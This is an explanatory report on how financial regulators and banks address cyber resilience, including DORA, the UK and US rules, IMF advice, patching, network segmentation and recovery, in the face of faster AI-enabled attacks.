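7. **Resilient technology.** It maintains and regularly tests its cyber defences, and keeps offline backups that nobody can alter.

Under the principles, banks should "assume that disruptions will occur". The IMF's premise in May that defences will be breached had therefore been official guidance for banks for five years.

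The principles are guidelines, which rank below the Committee's standards, such as those on bank capital. Member countries have agreed to implement the standards in full, and the Committee checks whether they do. It does not check whether countries implement guidelines, and the IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program does not grade countries on them. The principles are mainly for large, internationally active banks, and a bank faces penalties only if its own country has turned them into rules. Finextra's *Bank regulators warn over operational resilience challenges* reported that an assessment in early 2023 found uneven progress across banks and countries.

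Separate guidance covers **financial market infrastructures**, the shared systems through which firms make payments, settle trades and record them. It comes from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a group of securities regulators. In a press release, CPMI-IOSCO (2016) called it the first internationally agreed cyber guidance for the financial industry.

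CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) explains how to meet the two bodies' 2012 principles for these infrastructures when the danger is a cyberattack. It adds no new standards. The guidance covers governance, identification, protection, detection, and response and recovery. Testing, threat awareness and continuous learning apply to all five areas. The guidance also includes a goal for how quickly a system should restart.

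The guidance covers connections between institutions more fully than the Basel text does. It warns that a cyberattack can spread to a payment system from any participant or supplier, and from there to others. A small bank that sends few payments may be as dangerous in this respect as a large one, whereas with ordinary financial risk a participant's size is a fair guide to the harm it can do.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, published a toolkit on responding to cyber incidents in October 2020. It contains 49 practices covering governance, planning, analysis, mitigation, restoration, communication and later improvement. The FSB did not intend it as a standard, so firms and authorities are free to choose the practices that suit them.

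The **G7 Fundamental Elements of Cybersecurity for the Financial Sector**, from October 2016, are shorter and more general. The finance ministries and central banks of the seven countries agreed on eight elements: strategy, governance, risk assessment, monitoring, response, recovery, information sharing and continuous learning. The elements are non-binding and apply to public authorities as well as private firms. The G7 later added similar papers on suppliers, penetration testing, exercises and ransomware.

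In an annex, Crisanto and colleagues compare guidance from the FSB, the Basel Committee and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which published a paper on operational resilience in 2026. The three bodies agree on most basics. All three make the board responsible and expect firms to keep a list of critical services and the suppliers behind them, and to have continuity plans for when those services fail.

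Little of the guidance deals with attackers who use AI. Most of the material on AI is about controlling firms' own systems, for example by limiting what an AI agent can access and having a human approve its most consequential actions. The clearest exceptions are two FSB proposals: that firms patch faster as AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit vulnerabilities, and that they add AI-enabled scenarios to their tests. Both come from a 2026 consultation paper, not the 2020 toolkit.

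### Binding rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

**DORA** is the most comprehensive of the binding regimes. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in December 2022. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. It covers 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies, exchanges and crypto-asset service providers. The smallest firms get lighter requirements. It has five parts:

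- **Technology risk management.** Each firm needs a documented framework for protecting its systems, detecting trouble and recovering from it. Its management body is ultimately responsible.
- **Incidents.** Firms classify technology incidents by severity and report major ones to their supervisor.
- **Testing.** All firms test their systems, and the more important ones also face simulated attacks.
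- **Third-party risk.** Firms keep a register of their technology contracts and must include certain terms in them. EU authorities oversee the most critical providers directly.
- **Information sharing.** Firms may exchange intelligence about threats. This part is voluntary.

One requirement in the first part closely resembles the IMF's call for controls that stop attacks spreading. Firms must build network connections that they can instantly cut or segment to prevent contagion. The IMF's proposal therefore repeats an existing legal duty for EU banks, though the law leaves much of the design to the firm.

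National supervisors enforce DORA, and the European Central Bank (ECB) enforces it for the largest banks in the euro area. Member states set the penalties, so the same violation of the rules could cost a firm more in one country than in another.

The **UK operational resilience rules** start from firms' services rather than their technology. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued them in March 2021. They cover banks, building societies, insurers, the largest investment firms, exchanges, payment companies and the main market infrastructures. They don't cover many small firms, such as independent financial advisers.

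A firm must first list its important business services, such as letting customers withdraw cash. For each one, it sets an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption it judges bearable. It then maps what the service depends on and tests whether the firm could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. The board approves a written self-assessment. The rules took effect in March 2022, but firms had until 31 March 2025 to show they could stay within their tolerances.

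The rules concern the service, so the cause of a disruption makes little difference. A bank that cannot make payments for three days has the same problem whether the cause is a hacker, a flood or a bad software update. This suits the IMF's purposes fairly well, because such rules do not go out of date when methods of attack change.

UK regulators can fine firms and individual senior managers. In 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB Bank £48.65 million over a 2018 computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. No hacker was involved, but the regulators could still fine the bank under older rules on managing operational risk.

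### The patchwork in the United States

The United States has no single equivalent of DORA. Three federal agencies supervise banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Their basic cyber rule, a set of **interagency guidelines on information security** from 2001, requires every bank to have a written, board-approved security programme to protect customer information. The agencies can enforce these guidelines. In 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million over weaknesses in its risk management, after a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans.

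The guidelines were a response to a privacy law, so they deal mainly with keeping data secret. They leave out much of what worries the IMF, because an attack can stop payments without exposing any customer's data. The agencies addressed continuity more directly in a 2020 paper on **sound practices for operational resilience**, which collects existing rules and guidance and adds no new requirements. It applies only to the largest banks, generally those with more than $250 billion in assets, or more than $100 billion if they also have certain other risky features. A separate rule requires banks to notify their agency of serious incidents.

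**New York's Part 500** is more detailed than the federal rules. The New York State Department of Financial Services introduced it in 2017 and tightened it in 2023, and the last of those changes took effect in November 2025. It applies to banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the department, including many foreign banks' New York branches, but not to nationally chartered banks, which the OCC supervises.

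Part 500 requires firms to appoint a chief information security officer, test their defences against intrusion every year and ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when people log in. Each year, the chief executive and the security officer must certify that the firm complied or acknowledge where it did not. The department can fine firms that do not comply, and PayPal agreed to pay a $2 million penalty in January 2025.

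Many American firms organise this work with two voluntary frameworks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released version 2.0 of its **Cybersecurity Framework** in February 2024. Any organisation can use it. It sorts security into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 2.0 added the govern function, which covers who makes decisions about cyber risk and who answers for them.

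The **Cyber Risk Institute Profile** adapts the NIST framework to finance. The institute is a non-profit whose members are financial firms and trade associations. Its Profile turns the framework into 318 statements that a firm can check itself against, though smaller firms answer fewer. It also links the statements to the rules of various regulators, so a bank with several supervisors can prepare its evidence once instead of separately for each. Nobody can fine a firm for ignoring either framework, but an examiner may well ask what it uses instead.

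### What the IMF already advised

The IMF published its own advice, *Good Practices in Cyber Risk Regulation and Supervision* (Gaidosch, Islam and colleagues, 2026), four months before the May post. The paper draws on in-depth reviews of cyber supervision in 16 jurisdictions and on 108 technical assistance missions over four years. Two of its five authors, Gaidosch and Ravikumar, also wrote the May post. The paper is non-binding advice for regulators, and Gaidosch and colleagues say they do not intend to set standards.

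The summary of *Good Practices in Cyber Risk Regulation and Supervision* asks authorities for five things, which the June Note later called pillars:

1. Rules that cover both general technology risk and cyber risk.
2. Clear governance and rigorous risk management.
3. Systematic testing, and strong oversight of outside service providers.
4. Good supervision, which includes inspections, reviews of one topic across many firms, and simulation exercises.
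5. A strategy for the resilience of the whole sector.

Most of the May proposals fit under one of these. The chapter on system-wide risk is especially close to the May proposals. It recommends mapping the connections between firms and their suppliers, including severe cyberattacks in financial stability analysis, running stress tests on payment data, and sharing more threat intelligence across borders. It mentions AI only briefly, mainly as a tool for writing convincing fake messages and automating attacks. So the policies were largely ready before Mythos, and the model gave the IMF a reason to promote them more urgently.

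The January paper is also more sceptical about rules than the May post, which put resilience standards first. Gaidosch and colleagues want countries to have both requirements that supervisors can enforce and guidance that only describes a desirable result. But they conclude that how thoroughly supervisors do their work probably matters most, because attentive supervisors can make up for weak rules and strict rules achieve little without them. They would therefore put most of the effort into skills, people and processes. They base this on experience rather than a statistical comparison, but they have seen far more countries' systems than most people.

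Many poorer countries now have strong regulations but too few experts to check that firms follow them. Richer countries have gaps too. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025), a review of cyber supervision in one of the world's main banking centres, recommended stricter regulation, more effective supervision and better coordination.

The IMF uses the CPMI-IOSCO guidance when it assesses payment and settlement systems. Gaidosch and colleagues advise central banks to write binding requirements based on the guidance, so it presumably does not already have legal force everywhere.

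### One firm at a time

The table compares the frameworks on legal force and coverage. The last column shows whether each one deals with single firms or with the financial system as a whole. This classification is a judgement, since most of them contain some of both.

| Framework | Legal force | Who is covered | Single firms or whole system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel principles (2021) | Guidelines; binding only where national authorities adopt them | Large, internationally active banks | Single banks, including their outside connections |
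| CPMI-IOSCO guidance (2016) | Guidance on meeting the 2012 principles | Payment, clearing and settlement systems; trade repositories | Both |
| FSB toolkit (2020) | Optional practices | Financial firms; also useful to authorities | Mainly single firms |
| G7 Fundamental Elements (2016) | Non-binding | Financial firms and public authorities | Mainly single firms |
| DORA (2025) | EU law | 20 kinds of financial firm | Mainly single firms; system-wide for critical providers |
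| UK operational resilience rules (2022) | Binding rules | Banks, insurers, payment firms, exchanges and others | Single firms, with some regard to financial stability |
| US interagency guidelines (2001) | Enforceable | Banks | Single banks |
| US sound practices (2020) | Advisory | The largest banks | Mainly single banks |
| New York Part 500 (2017) | State regulation | Firms with a licence from the department | Single firms |
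| NIST framework 2.0 (2024) | Voluntary | Any organisation | Single organisations |
| Cyber Risk Institute Profile | Voluntary | Financial firms | Single firms |
| IMF good practices (2026) | Advice | Financial authorities | Both |

Rules for individual firms help the system, since a bank that recovers quickly causes less trouble for others. But they can miss correlated failures. Suppose ten banks use the same cloud company, and each plans to move its payments to the same backup company in an emergency. A supervisor who checks the plans one by one could approve all ten. But if the first company fails, all ten banks will turn to the backup on the same day, and it may have capacity for only three.

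Someone has to compare the ten plans to see the problem. Under the Basel principles, each bank should map its own dependencies, but nobody is responsible for combining the maps. DORA comes closer, because firms must make their registers of technology contracts available to the authorities. The IMF's call for supervision of systemic transmission channels therefore goes further than most of these frameworks.

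### Should authorities reinforce these rules or replace them?

Crisanto and colleagues reviewed the responses to Mythos in 11 jurisdictions and found that financial authorities had so far strengthened their existing frameworks instead of writing separate cyber regimes for AI. In their view, frontier AI does not change the foundations of cyber resilience, but firms have to carry out the established practices much faster.

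Most of the responses they list are letters, bulletins, speeches and task forces. Some came before the May post. In April, South Africa's Prudential Authority told firms how to prepare for attacks accelerated by AI, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to its industry. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority sent banks a circular in June, and the ECB wrote to bank chief executives in July. New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance on coping with a heightened threat. Hong Kong's plan for a new testing framework is probably the closest on the list to a new set of requirements.

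The finding can't show that authorities think the present rules are enough. Crisanto and colleagues published in September 2026, five months after Mythos appeared. Financial rules take much longer than that to write, so even an authority that wanted a new regime would have started with a letter. The European Commission, for example, proposed DORA in September 2020, and it did not apply until January 2025.

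International committees have also moved slowly. In June the Basel Committee (2026) published a report on how banks manage technology risk, but it covers only non-malicious incidents, such as faults and mistakes. The Committee promised to keep monitoring how AI models affect banks' cyber security.

In the June Note, Adrian and colleagues call the Basel principles an important foundation, but say the existing frameworks were not designed for AI that can search many systems for weaknesses and exploit them at machine speed. They want supervisors to adapt their expectations, stress tests and incident plans.

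In January, Gaidosch and colleagues advised firms to test patches before installing them, so that a faulty update does not cause an outage. Attackers now often exploit flaws before firms can finish testing.

Speed may nevertheless be the easier problem to solve within the current rules, because many of them are broadly worded. In 2021 a supervisor might have thought it implausible that an attack would disable five large banks for a week. If the supervisor now considers that plausible, the Basel principles and the UK rules already call for banks to test for such scenarios, and the supervisor need only write to banks to tell them so. Detailed rules are less flexible, which is one reason Gaidosch and colleagues generally prefer rules about outcomes.

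Supervisors' letters are less useful against failures that hit many firms at once. A supervisor cannot gain the power to inspect a cloud company by reinterpreting a rule about one bank's suppliers, and may have no right to share one bank's plans with another authority. Legislators would have to grant those powers, as the EU did for critical providers. Adrian and colleagues say a "more fundamental overhaul" of defensive frameworks may become necessary over the medium term, though they do not ask for a complete redesign.

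## What would stronger operational resilience require of a financial firm?

In May the IMF put "robust resilience standards" first among its priorities but did not explain what a firm would have to do to meet them. Much of what they would require follows from the IMF's premise that attackers will sometimes get in. A bank that accepts this has to know which systems it runs, fix known weaknesses in them quickly and stop an intruder from moving further through them. It also has to keep critical services running during an attack and rebuild whatever the attacker damaged. Well-run banks tried to do all of this before Mythos, but they now have less time for each step.

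### Knowing what there is to protect

A bank cannot patch software it doesn't know it has. A large bank may run thousands of applications, some inherited from banks it bought decades ago, and many contain open-source components that nobody at the bank chose. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what other software does. A fix was soon available, but many companies spent weeks finding out where they had Log4j, because it was built into other suppliers' products.

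In June 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which British financial firms and authorities prepare together for disruptions, published guidance on frontier AI. According to FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026), CMORG wants firms to keep track of internet-facing systems, user and software accounts, AI systems, connections to third parties, and everything each business service depends on. Each item should have a clear owner, partly because someone may have to decide in the middle of the night whether to take a system offline.

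An inventory also helps a bank decide what to fix first. Security teams often rank flaws by a standard severity score, which doesn't reflect where in the bank the software runs. Firms told the UK regulator, the FCA, that AI models can combine several lower-rated flaws into one route into a system, according to its September 2026 review, *Frontier AI cyber resilience*. For example, one flaw might reveal a list of user names and another might let any user read a file that contains a password, though neither looks urgent alone. Several firms therefore focus more on the disruption a whole attack route could cause, which requires knowing how their systems connect.

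### Patching

A patch that takes minutes to install on a home computer takes a bank much longer, because staff have to find the affected systems, test the patch on copies of them and get the change approved. They then usually wait for a maintenance window, often a weekend night, when an interruption would affect few customers. Deloitte points out that older systems slow this further, because a change to one component can affect others and the bank has to test them all.

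CMORG warned that firms may have to fix flaws in days, and in some cases hours, rather than weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). Banks are unlikely to manage this by asking the same staff to work faster. CMORG advises them to agree on an emergency procedure in advance, so that fixes aren't delayed while staff find out who can approve an urgent change.

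When a bank cannot patch a flaw at once, because no fix exists yet or an old application would stop working, CMORG recommends compensating controls, which are other protections that make the flaw harder to exploit. The bank might switch off the vulnerable feature, block outside traffic to it or disconnect the system from the internet.

The UK's NCSC recommends automatic "hot patching" where suppliers offer it, Computer Weekly reports. A hot patch changes a program while it is running, so the service doesn't have to stop. Where hot patching isn't available, the NCSC wants organisations to prepare for frequent updates on a large scale and to accept some disruption.

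For many firms, fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. In the FCA review, firms that used AI tools to look for vulnerabilities said experts sometimes rejected a large share of the results, but the genuine flaws that remained still put considerable pressure on the people who test and install fixes. A bank that buys a better scanner without hiring more of those people will mostly add to its backlog of unfixed flaws.

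### Containing an intruder

Three controls do most of the work of reducing the blast radius. They overlap, but each limits something different.

**Network segmentation** divides a firm's network into sections and allows only approved connections between them, which limits the machines an intruder can reach. For example, an infected laptop can reach the email server but not the payment server, which accepts no connections from laptops.

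**Zero-trust access** limits who can use a connection by checking the user, the device and the system requested on every request, even if the person has just logged in. An attacker with a stolen password might still fail the check because the bank doesn't recognise their device.

**Least privilege** limits each account to the permissions its work requires. A clerk who only needs to view payments should not be able to create them, and a program that produces reports should be able to read the customer database but not delete it. An intruder who takes over an account gets only that account's permissions.

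Suppose an attacker takes over a marketing employee's laptop. Segmentation blocks the direct route from the laptop to the payment server. The attacker may then look for the password of an administrator with access to the server, but zero trust makes that password harder to use from the laptop. If the attacker gets through anyway, least privilege may mean that the administrator's account can be used to restart the server but not to send money.

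Software that installs updates, makes backups or monitors computers is a weak point because it has to work across the whole network and often has wide permissions in every section. An attacker who controls it can move between sections without having to breach the barriers between them, so a bank has to protect these tools at least as carefully as its payment system.

A design can also work less well in practice than intended. UK authorities require the most important financial firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems. In 2025 these tests showed that firms often failed to keep their systems securely configured, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

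Containment has to be quick as well. Criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move to another system in 2025, which leaves an analyst little time to notice an alert, understand it and get permission to disconnect a server. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* recommends detecting and responding to stolen credentials within minutes rather than hours, with automatic password resets and account lockouts. CMORG suggests firms explore automating the first steps of containment. But automatic containment can itself cause outages if an unusual but legitimate burst of payments triggers it.

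The IMF was right to call such controls costly and complex. Before a bank can block unnecessary connections, it must learn which ones are necessary, and the people who built its older systems may have retired without recording this. If the bank blocks the wrong connection, it may stop its own payments.

### Keeping critical services running

A bank needs another way to provide its critical services if containment fails or if it has to switch off its own systems to stop an intruder. Large banks normally have a second data centre for use after a fire or flood, but it may be of little help in a cyberattack. It usually runs the same software, with the same flaws. It also often copies data from the main site within seconds, so if an intruder corrupts the account records there, the copies are soon corrupted too.

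In October 2025 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published examples of how firms, mainly large ones, prepare for disruptions. Many were testing a switch to a third site or to a stand-in service, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025). The most advanced firms looked beyond the length of a disruption to the value and number of transactions affected, which activities were critical and who would suffer.

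These measures help a bank decide how to use limited capacity. If it can process only 5% of its usual payments, it could start with wages and the large payments that other banks need to meet their own obligations. Customers would still face delays, but the bank would be less likely to cause a cash shortage elsewhere.

### Rebuilding from bare metal

On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about AI and cyber risk. ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) quotes him on the importance of being able to restore critical systems and data "from 'bare metal'" after a significant incident. Bare metal is a computer with nothing installed on it. Rebuilding from bare metal takes much longer than removing the malicious software,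 but it is safer because an intruder may have left hidden ways back in, and it is very hard to be sure of finding them all.

A rebuild would go roughly like this:

1. Disconnect the damaged systems and keep copies for investigators.
2. Install operating systems on clean machines from copies known to be safe.
3. Rebuild the system that checks users' identities, since nobody can safely log in to anything else without it.
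4. Install the applications behind the most critical services, in the order in which they depend on one another.
5. Load the data from a backup that the intruder could not reach.
6. Compare the restored records with those of other banks and payment systems, and add the missing transactions.

The fifth step depends on backups prepared in advance. Ransomware criminals often look for these first, because a bank that can restore its data has less reason to pay. An immutable backup can't be changed or deleted for a set period, even by the bank's own administrators. An isolated backup sits on a separate network with separate logins, so an intruder who controls the main network can't reach it. A bank needs both protections, because an immutable backup is of little use if the intruder can disable the machines that read it.

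Even with good backups, the bank has to choose which one to use. Suppose an intruder gets in on the 1st of the month, starts altering account records on the 10th and shuts everything down on the 20th. The backup from the 19th contains false balances, while the one from the 9th has correct balances but may contain the intruder's hidden software. The bank would therefore take its programs from a clean source and only the data from the backup of the 9th, then reconstruct 11 days of transactions from other records. A bank should check its data regularly, because detecting altered records sooner would leave fewer days to reconstruct.

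The British government's National Risk Register describes a much worse case, in which attackers overwrite data throughout the financial infrastructure. According to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money. This is a planning scenario rather than a forecast, but it explains why Bailey cares about rebuilding systems as well as keeping backups.

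Bailey set no time limit for a rebuild and proposed no test. The FSB (2026) said only that it was considering what steps it could take. British banks' regulators had already suggested in October 2025 that boards discuss how their firms would restore and rebuild systems and data after a successful attack, according to FIN's *Regulators publish guidance on cyber response and recovery* (2025).

### What UK authorities and CMORG want firms to do

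The UK has provided some of the most detailed public advice on frontier AI for financial firms. On 15 May 2026, eight days after the IMF's post, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on cyber resilience. CMORG's guidance followed in early June. The table pairs each of the statement's five points with the closest advice from CMORG.

| Area | Joint statement | CMORG guidance |
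|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Boards and senior managers should understand frontier AI risks well enough to set direction. Spending should reflect the threat, including from systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should consider whether they have suitable insurance. | Give executives clear responsibility, enter AI-linked security risks in the risk register, and agree on how to weigh rapid fixes against keeping services available. |
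| Vulnerabilities | Firms should assess and fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate, while managing the risks of the changes. | Set targets for fixes according to risk, agree on emergency procedures and use compensating controls where a patch has to wait. |
| Third parties | Firms should identify, monitor and manage outside software and services, including open-source software, and be ready to fix many flaws that third parties report. | Know the critical suppliers, strengthen contracts and plan for large-scale patching across connected systems. |
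| Protection | Firms should control access and secure networks and data, to limit what an AI model could attack and the damage it could do. They should consider automated and AI-enabled defences. | Design for containment and least privilege, remove unnecessary services, and remove or isolate outdated technology. |
| Response and recovery | Firms should be able to respond and recover quickly, and should consider the October 2025 examples of effective practice. | Monitor key systems, train front-line analysts and explore automatic containment. |

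Neither document creates new obligations. According to a footnote, the joint statement brings together existing messages, and Crisanto and colleagues note that CMORG's guidance is voluntary. The statement may still affect how regulators apply binding rules. After May 2026, a British bank would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect faster attacks.

Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) says it is unclear whether all firms should consider AI-enabled defences or only those that already use frontier AI. It recommends that each firm record its reasons for using or not using such tools.

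CMORG's most useful addition is probably its advice on choosing between fixing a flaw quickly and keeping a service available. The authorities ask for both faster fixes and well-managed risks. CMORG acknowledges that these goals can conflict, and wants a firm's leaders to decide in advance how much disruption they will accept for a quick fix. Otherwise the decision may fall to a technician who would be blamed for an outage but get little credit for preventing an attack.

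### Do existing rules set time limits?

The best-known limit applies to payment, clearing and settlement systems. The Association of Corporate Treasurers reports that, under 2016 guidance from the CPMI and IOSCO, such a system should be able to resume critical operations safely within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day. Settlement has a same-day deadline because other firms' payments may depend on money due that day.

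Two hours is very little time to recover from a cyberattack. Operators can restart a system quickly after a power cut because they know what went wrong. After an intrusion, they may not know whether the data are correct or the intruder has gone, and a hasty restart could send false payments or infect connected banks. The guidance therefore lets operators judge when it is safe to resume. They should also plan for missing the target, according to iTnews' *Regulators demand clearing houses recover from a hack within two hours*. According to The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights "Serious" Cyber Security Concern in FMIs*, a later CPMI-IOSCO review found that a small number of systems had no plans designed to meet the target, which the reviewers called a serious concern.

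UK rules require each firm to set its own limits on disruption, called impact tolerances, and to show that it can stay within them. A bank might decide that customers can go without cash machines for a day but without card payments for only a few hours. After a cyber stress test in 2024, the Bank of England and the PRA told large banks to also consider how much disruption to payments and settlement the Bank's Financial Policy Committee would tolerate, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025). A bank's own customers might put up with a delay that would cause serious trouble for other banks.

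DORA also lets firms set most numerical targets themselves. For each function, a firm sets a recovery time objective (how soon the function must work again) and a recovery point objective (how much recent data the firm can tolerate losing). But the detailed EU rules under DORA set a two-hour recovery limit for critical functions at central counterparties, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers, and at central securities depositories, which record who owns securities. When a firm restores backups on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original ones.

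None of these rules sets a fixed number of days for firms to install a patch. The EU rules come closest, requiring firms to scan the systems behind critical functions for vulnerabilities at least once a week, set their own deadlines for installing patches, and have a procedure for missed deadlines. Some standards outside financial regulation do set a fixed deadline. Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate, requires organisations to fix serious flaws within 14 days, and the payment card industry's security standard allows a month for critical ones.

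Deadlines for fixing security flaws make more sense if they depend on the risk, though this makes them harder for a supervisor to check. A single deadline for all banks would probably do little good. Fourteen days, for example, is too long for a flaw that attackers start using on the third day, and may be unnecessarily short for one on an isolated machine.

### What faster patching and segmentation each achieve

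An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures differ. A bank installs patches every 30 days. A supplier discloses a serious flaw and releases the patch just after one of these rounds, so the bank won't install it for 30 days. Attackers start using the flaw on day 5, which leaves the bank exposed for 25 days. (This is the worst case. If patches came out at random times during the month, the average exposure would be about 10 days.)

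Each day the bank leaves the flaw unpatched adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a break-in, so 25 days add up to 10%. A break-in on the bank's undivided network would cost $200 million, so the expected damage is $20 million. The bank could instead install the patch within 10 days, or divide its network so that a break-in costs only $40 million.

The last two columns of the table keep the other assumptions but have attackers start five days before the patch exists, as they did with the Citrix and Ivanti flaws.

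| Defence | Cost of a break-in | Exposed days, attacks start after the patch | Expected damage | Exposed days, attacks start before the patch | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly patching, undivided network | $200m | 25 | $20m | 35 | $28m |
| Patching within 10 days, undivided network | $200m | 5 | $4m | 15 | $12m |
| Monthly patching, segmented network | $40m | 25 | $4m | 35 | $5.6m |
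| Patching within 10 days, segmented network | $40m | 5 | $0.8m | 15 | $2.4m |

Faster patching and segmentation each reduce the expected damage by 80% when attackers start after the patch comes out. If attackers start before then, faster patching reduces the damage by only 57%, because the bank has nothing to install for the first five days. Segmentation still reduces it by 80%, since it limits the harm from a break-in, however the attacker got in. This supports the IMF's high ranking of controls that stop attacks spreading, now that attackers exploit so many flaws almost immediately.

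The 80% figures come from the example's assumptions. At a real bank, segmentation might reduce the damage by much less if the attacker reached a tool that works in every section. The example also leaves out the damage a patch can cause.

### When the fix causes the outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software, which watches for intruders on other companies' computers. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could not start up properly to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. The outage disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies apart from Microsoft, including more than $1 billion for banks.

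CrowdStrike's update contained data that help the software recognise new kinds of attack, not a patch for a vulnerability. The company sent it to everyone at once because such data go out of date quickly. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind as a precaution, but their setting did not apply to this kind of update. The case shows what can go wrong when speed takes priority over testing. It also suggests a simple safeguard, which is to install an update on a few machines and wait an hour or two before installing it on the rest. CrowdStrike has since started to release these updates in stages.

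The risk of outages changes the calculation in the example. Suppose that a fully tested patch has a 0.2% chance of causing an outage, a hurried one has a 1% chance, and an outage costs $50 million. Hurrying then adds $0.4 million to the expected cost of every patch. On the undivided network, hurrying saves $16 million, but only if attackers use the flaw within the month. It therefore lowers the bank's expected costs only if attackers would use more than one in 40 of the flaws in that time. On the segmented network, the saving is $3.2 million, so attackers would have to use more than one in eight.

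A bank should rush patches only for flaws that attackers are already using or can easily reach from the internet. Attackers have so far used only a small share of published flaws, and a bank that rushed every patch could easily lose more from its own mistakes than from attacks. A segmented network gives it more time to test the other patches. Cheaper AI-enabled attacks may increase the share of flaws that attackers use, which would strengthen the case for rushing patches.

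The problem is hardest with old systems. Some no longer get patches because the supplier has stopped supporting them, and others are so fragile that staff avoid changing them. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* lists replacing systems that cannot meet security needs as a short-term task. That is reasonable for an old file server, but a large bank can take years to replace its core account system, and the migration is risky, as TSB found in 2018. Isolating the old system is a more realistic first step.

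### Planned downtime and what it costs

Banks' trade associations want more freedom to interrupt services. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents large financial firms worldwide, argues that frontier AI strengthens the case for faster patching, even outside normal maintenance windows. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the IIF wants planned downtime to be treated as responsible security practice, not as an operational failure. In *Frontier AI*, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks in European wholesale markets, says firms may have to accept more downtime to patch and wants ECB supervisors to allow for this.

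An hour's planned interruption early on a Sunday, with notice to customers, does much less harm than three days of unplanned failure. If a supervisor treats the two alike, a bank has a reason to leave a dangerous flaw unpatched until the next maintenance window. But many payment services now run day and night, so even a planned interruption will stop some payments.

Banks also benefit from lenient treatment of outages, and better systems would need fewer outages. A bank that can patch half of its servers while the other half handle the traffic can often keep the service running. Supervisors could reasonably accept more planned downtime while asking each bank to explain why it still needs so much.

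There is little public evidence on what these measures would cost. The IMF staff give no figures for segmentation, and the losses from the CrowdStrike outage show only how much damage one very bad update can do. FIN reports that UK Finance, the British banks' association, expects more frequent patching to bring extra costs, limits on testing, possible outages and "change fatigue" among staff who have to deal with too many changes at once.

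A lack of skilled people may limit firms more than a lack of money. Firms in the FCA review identified organisational readiness as the main challenge. AFME asked supervisors to change some of their planned work with banks because it occupies the cyber specialists who would otherwise be fixing flaws. In July, the ECB wrote to bank chief executives to ask for proactive measures against AI-enabled attacks.

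## How would supervision change?

Supervisors see only a small part of a bank's computer systems, so they rely on what the bank tells them, what inspectors find and how the bank performs in tests. The IMF would keep these methods and add more stress tests, but wants supervisors to use them to find out whether trouble at one firm would spread to others.

### What a cyber supervisor does today

The ECB directly supervises a little over 100 of the euro area's largest banks. A Joint Supervisory Team, with staff from the ECB and national authorities, follows each one. Its work on cyber risk includes:

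- **Questionnaires.** Once a year the bank fills in the IT Risk Questionnaire, in which it rates its own technology risks and controls.
- **Reviews.** Supervisors examine one topic, such as outsourcing, at several banks and compare the results.
- **Inspections.** A team spends weeks at the bank, interviewing staff and checking whether its controls work as described.
- **Tests.** The bank undergoes a simulated attack or shows how it would recover from one.

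Supervisors record the weaknesses they find and set dates for fixing them. The results feed into the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, a yearly assessment of each bank that can lead to a higher capital requirement. Operational resilience was already prominent in this work before Mythos. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) put operational resilience and technology capabilities alongside resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks.

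Most of these methods assess one bank at a time, so a weakness that many banks share shows up only if someone compares the results. Adrian and colleagues want authorities to add signs of cyber risk to the dashboards they already use to track risks to the whole financial system, such as falling house prices or rising debt.

### What boards would have to answer for

Rules in the main financial centres already make a bank's board responsible for cyber risk. Under DORA, for example, directors must approve the firm's digital resilience strategy and keep their knowledge up to date through regular training. The IMF's call for board-level oversight therefore adds little to the law, but supervisors have become more specific about what they expect directors to do.

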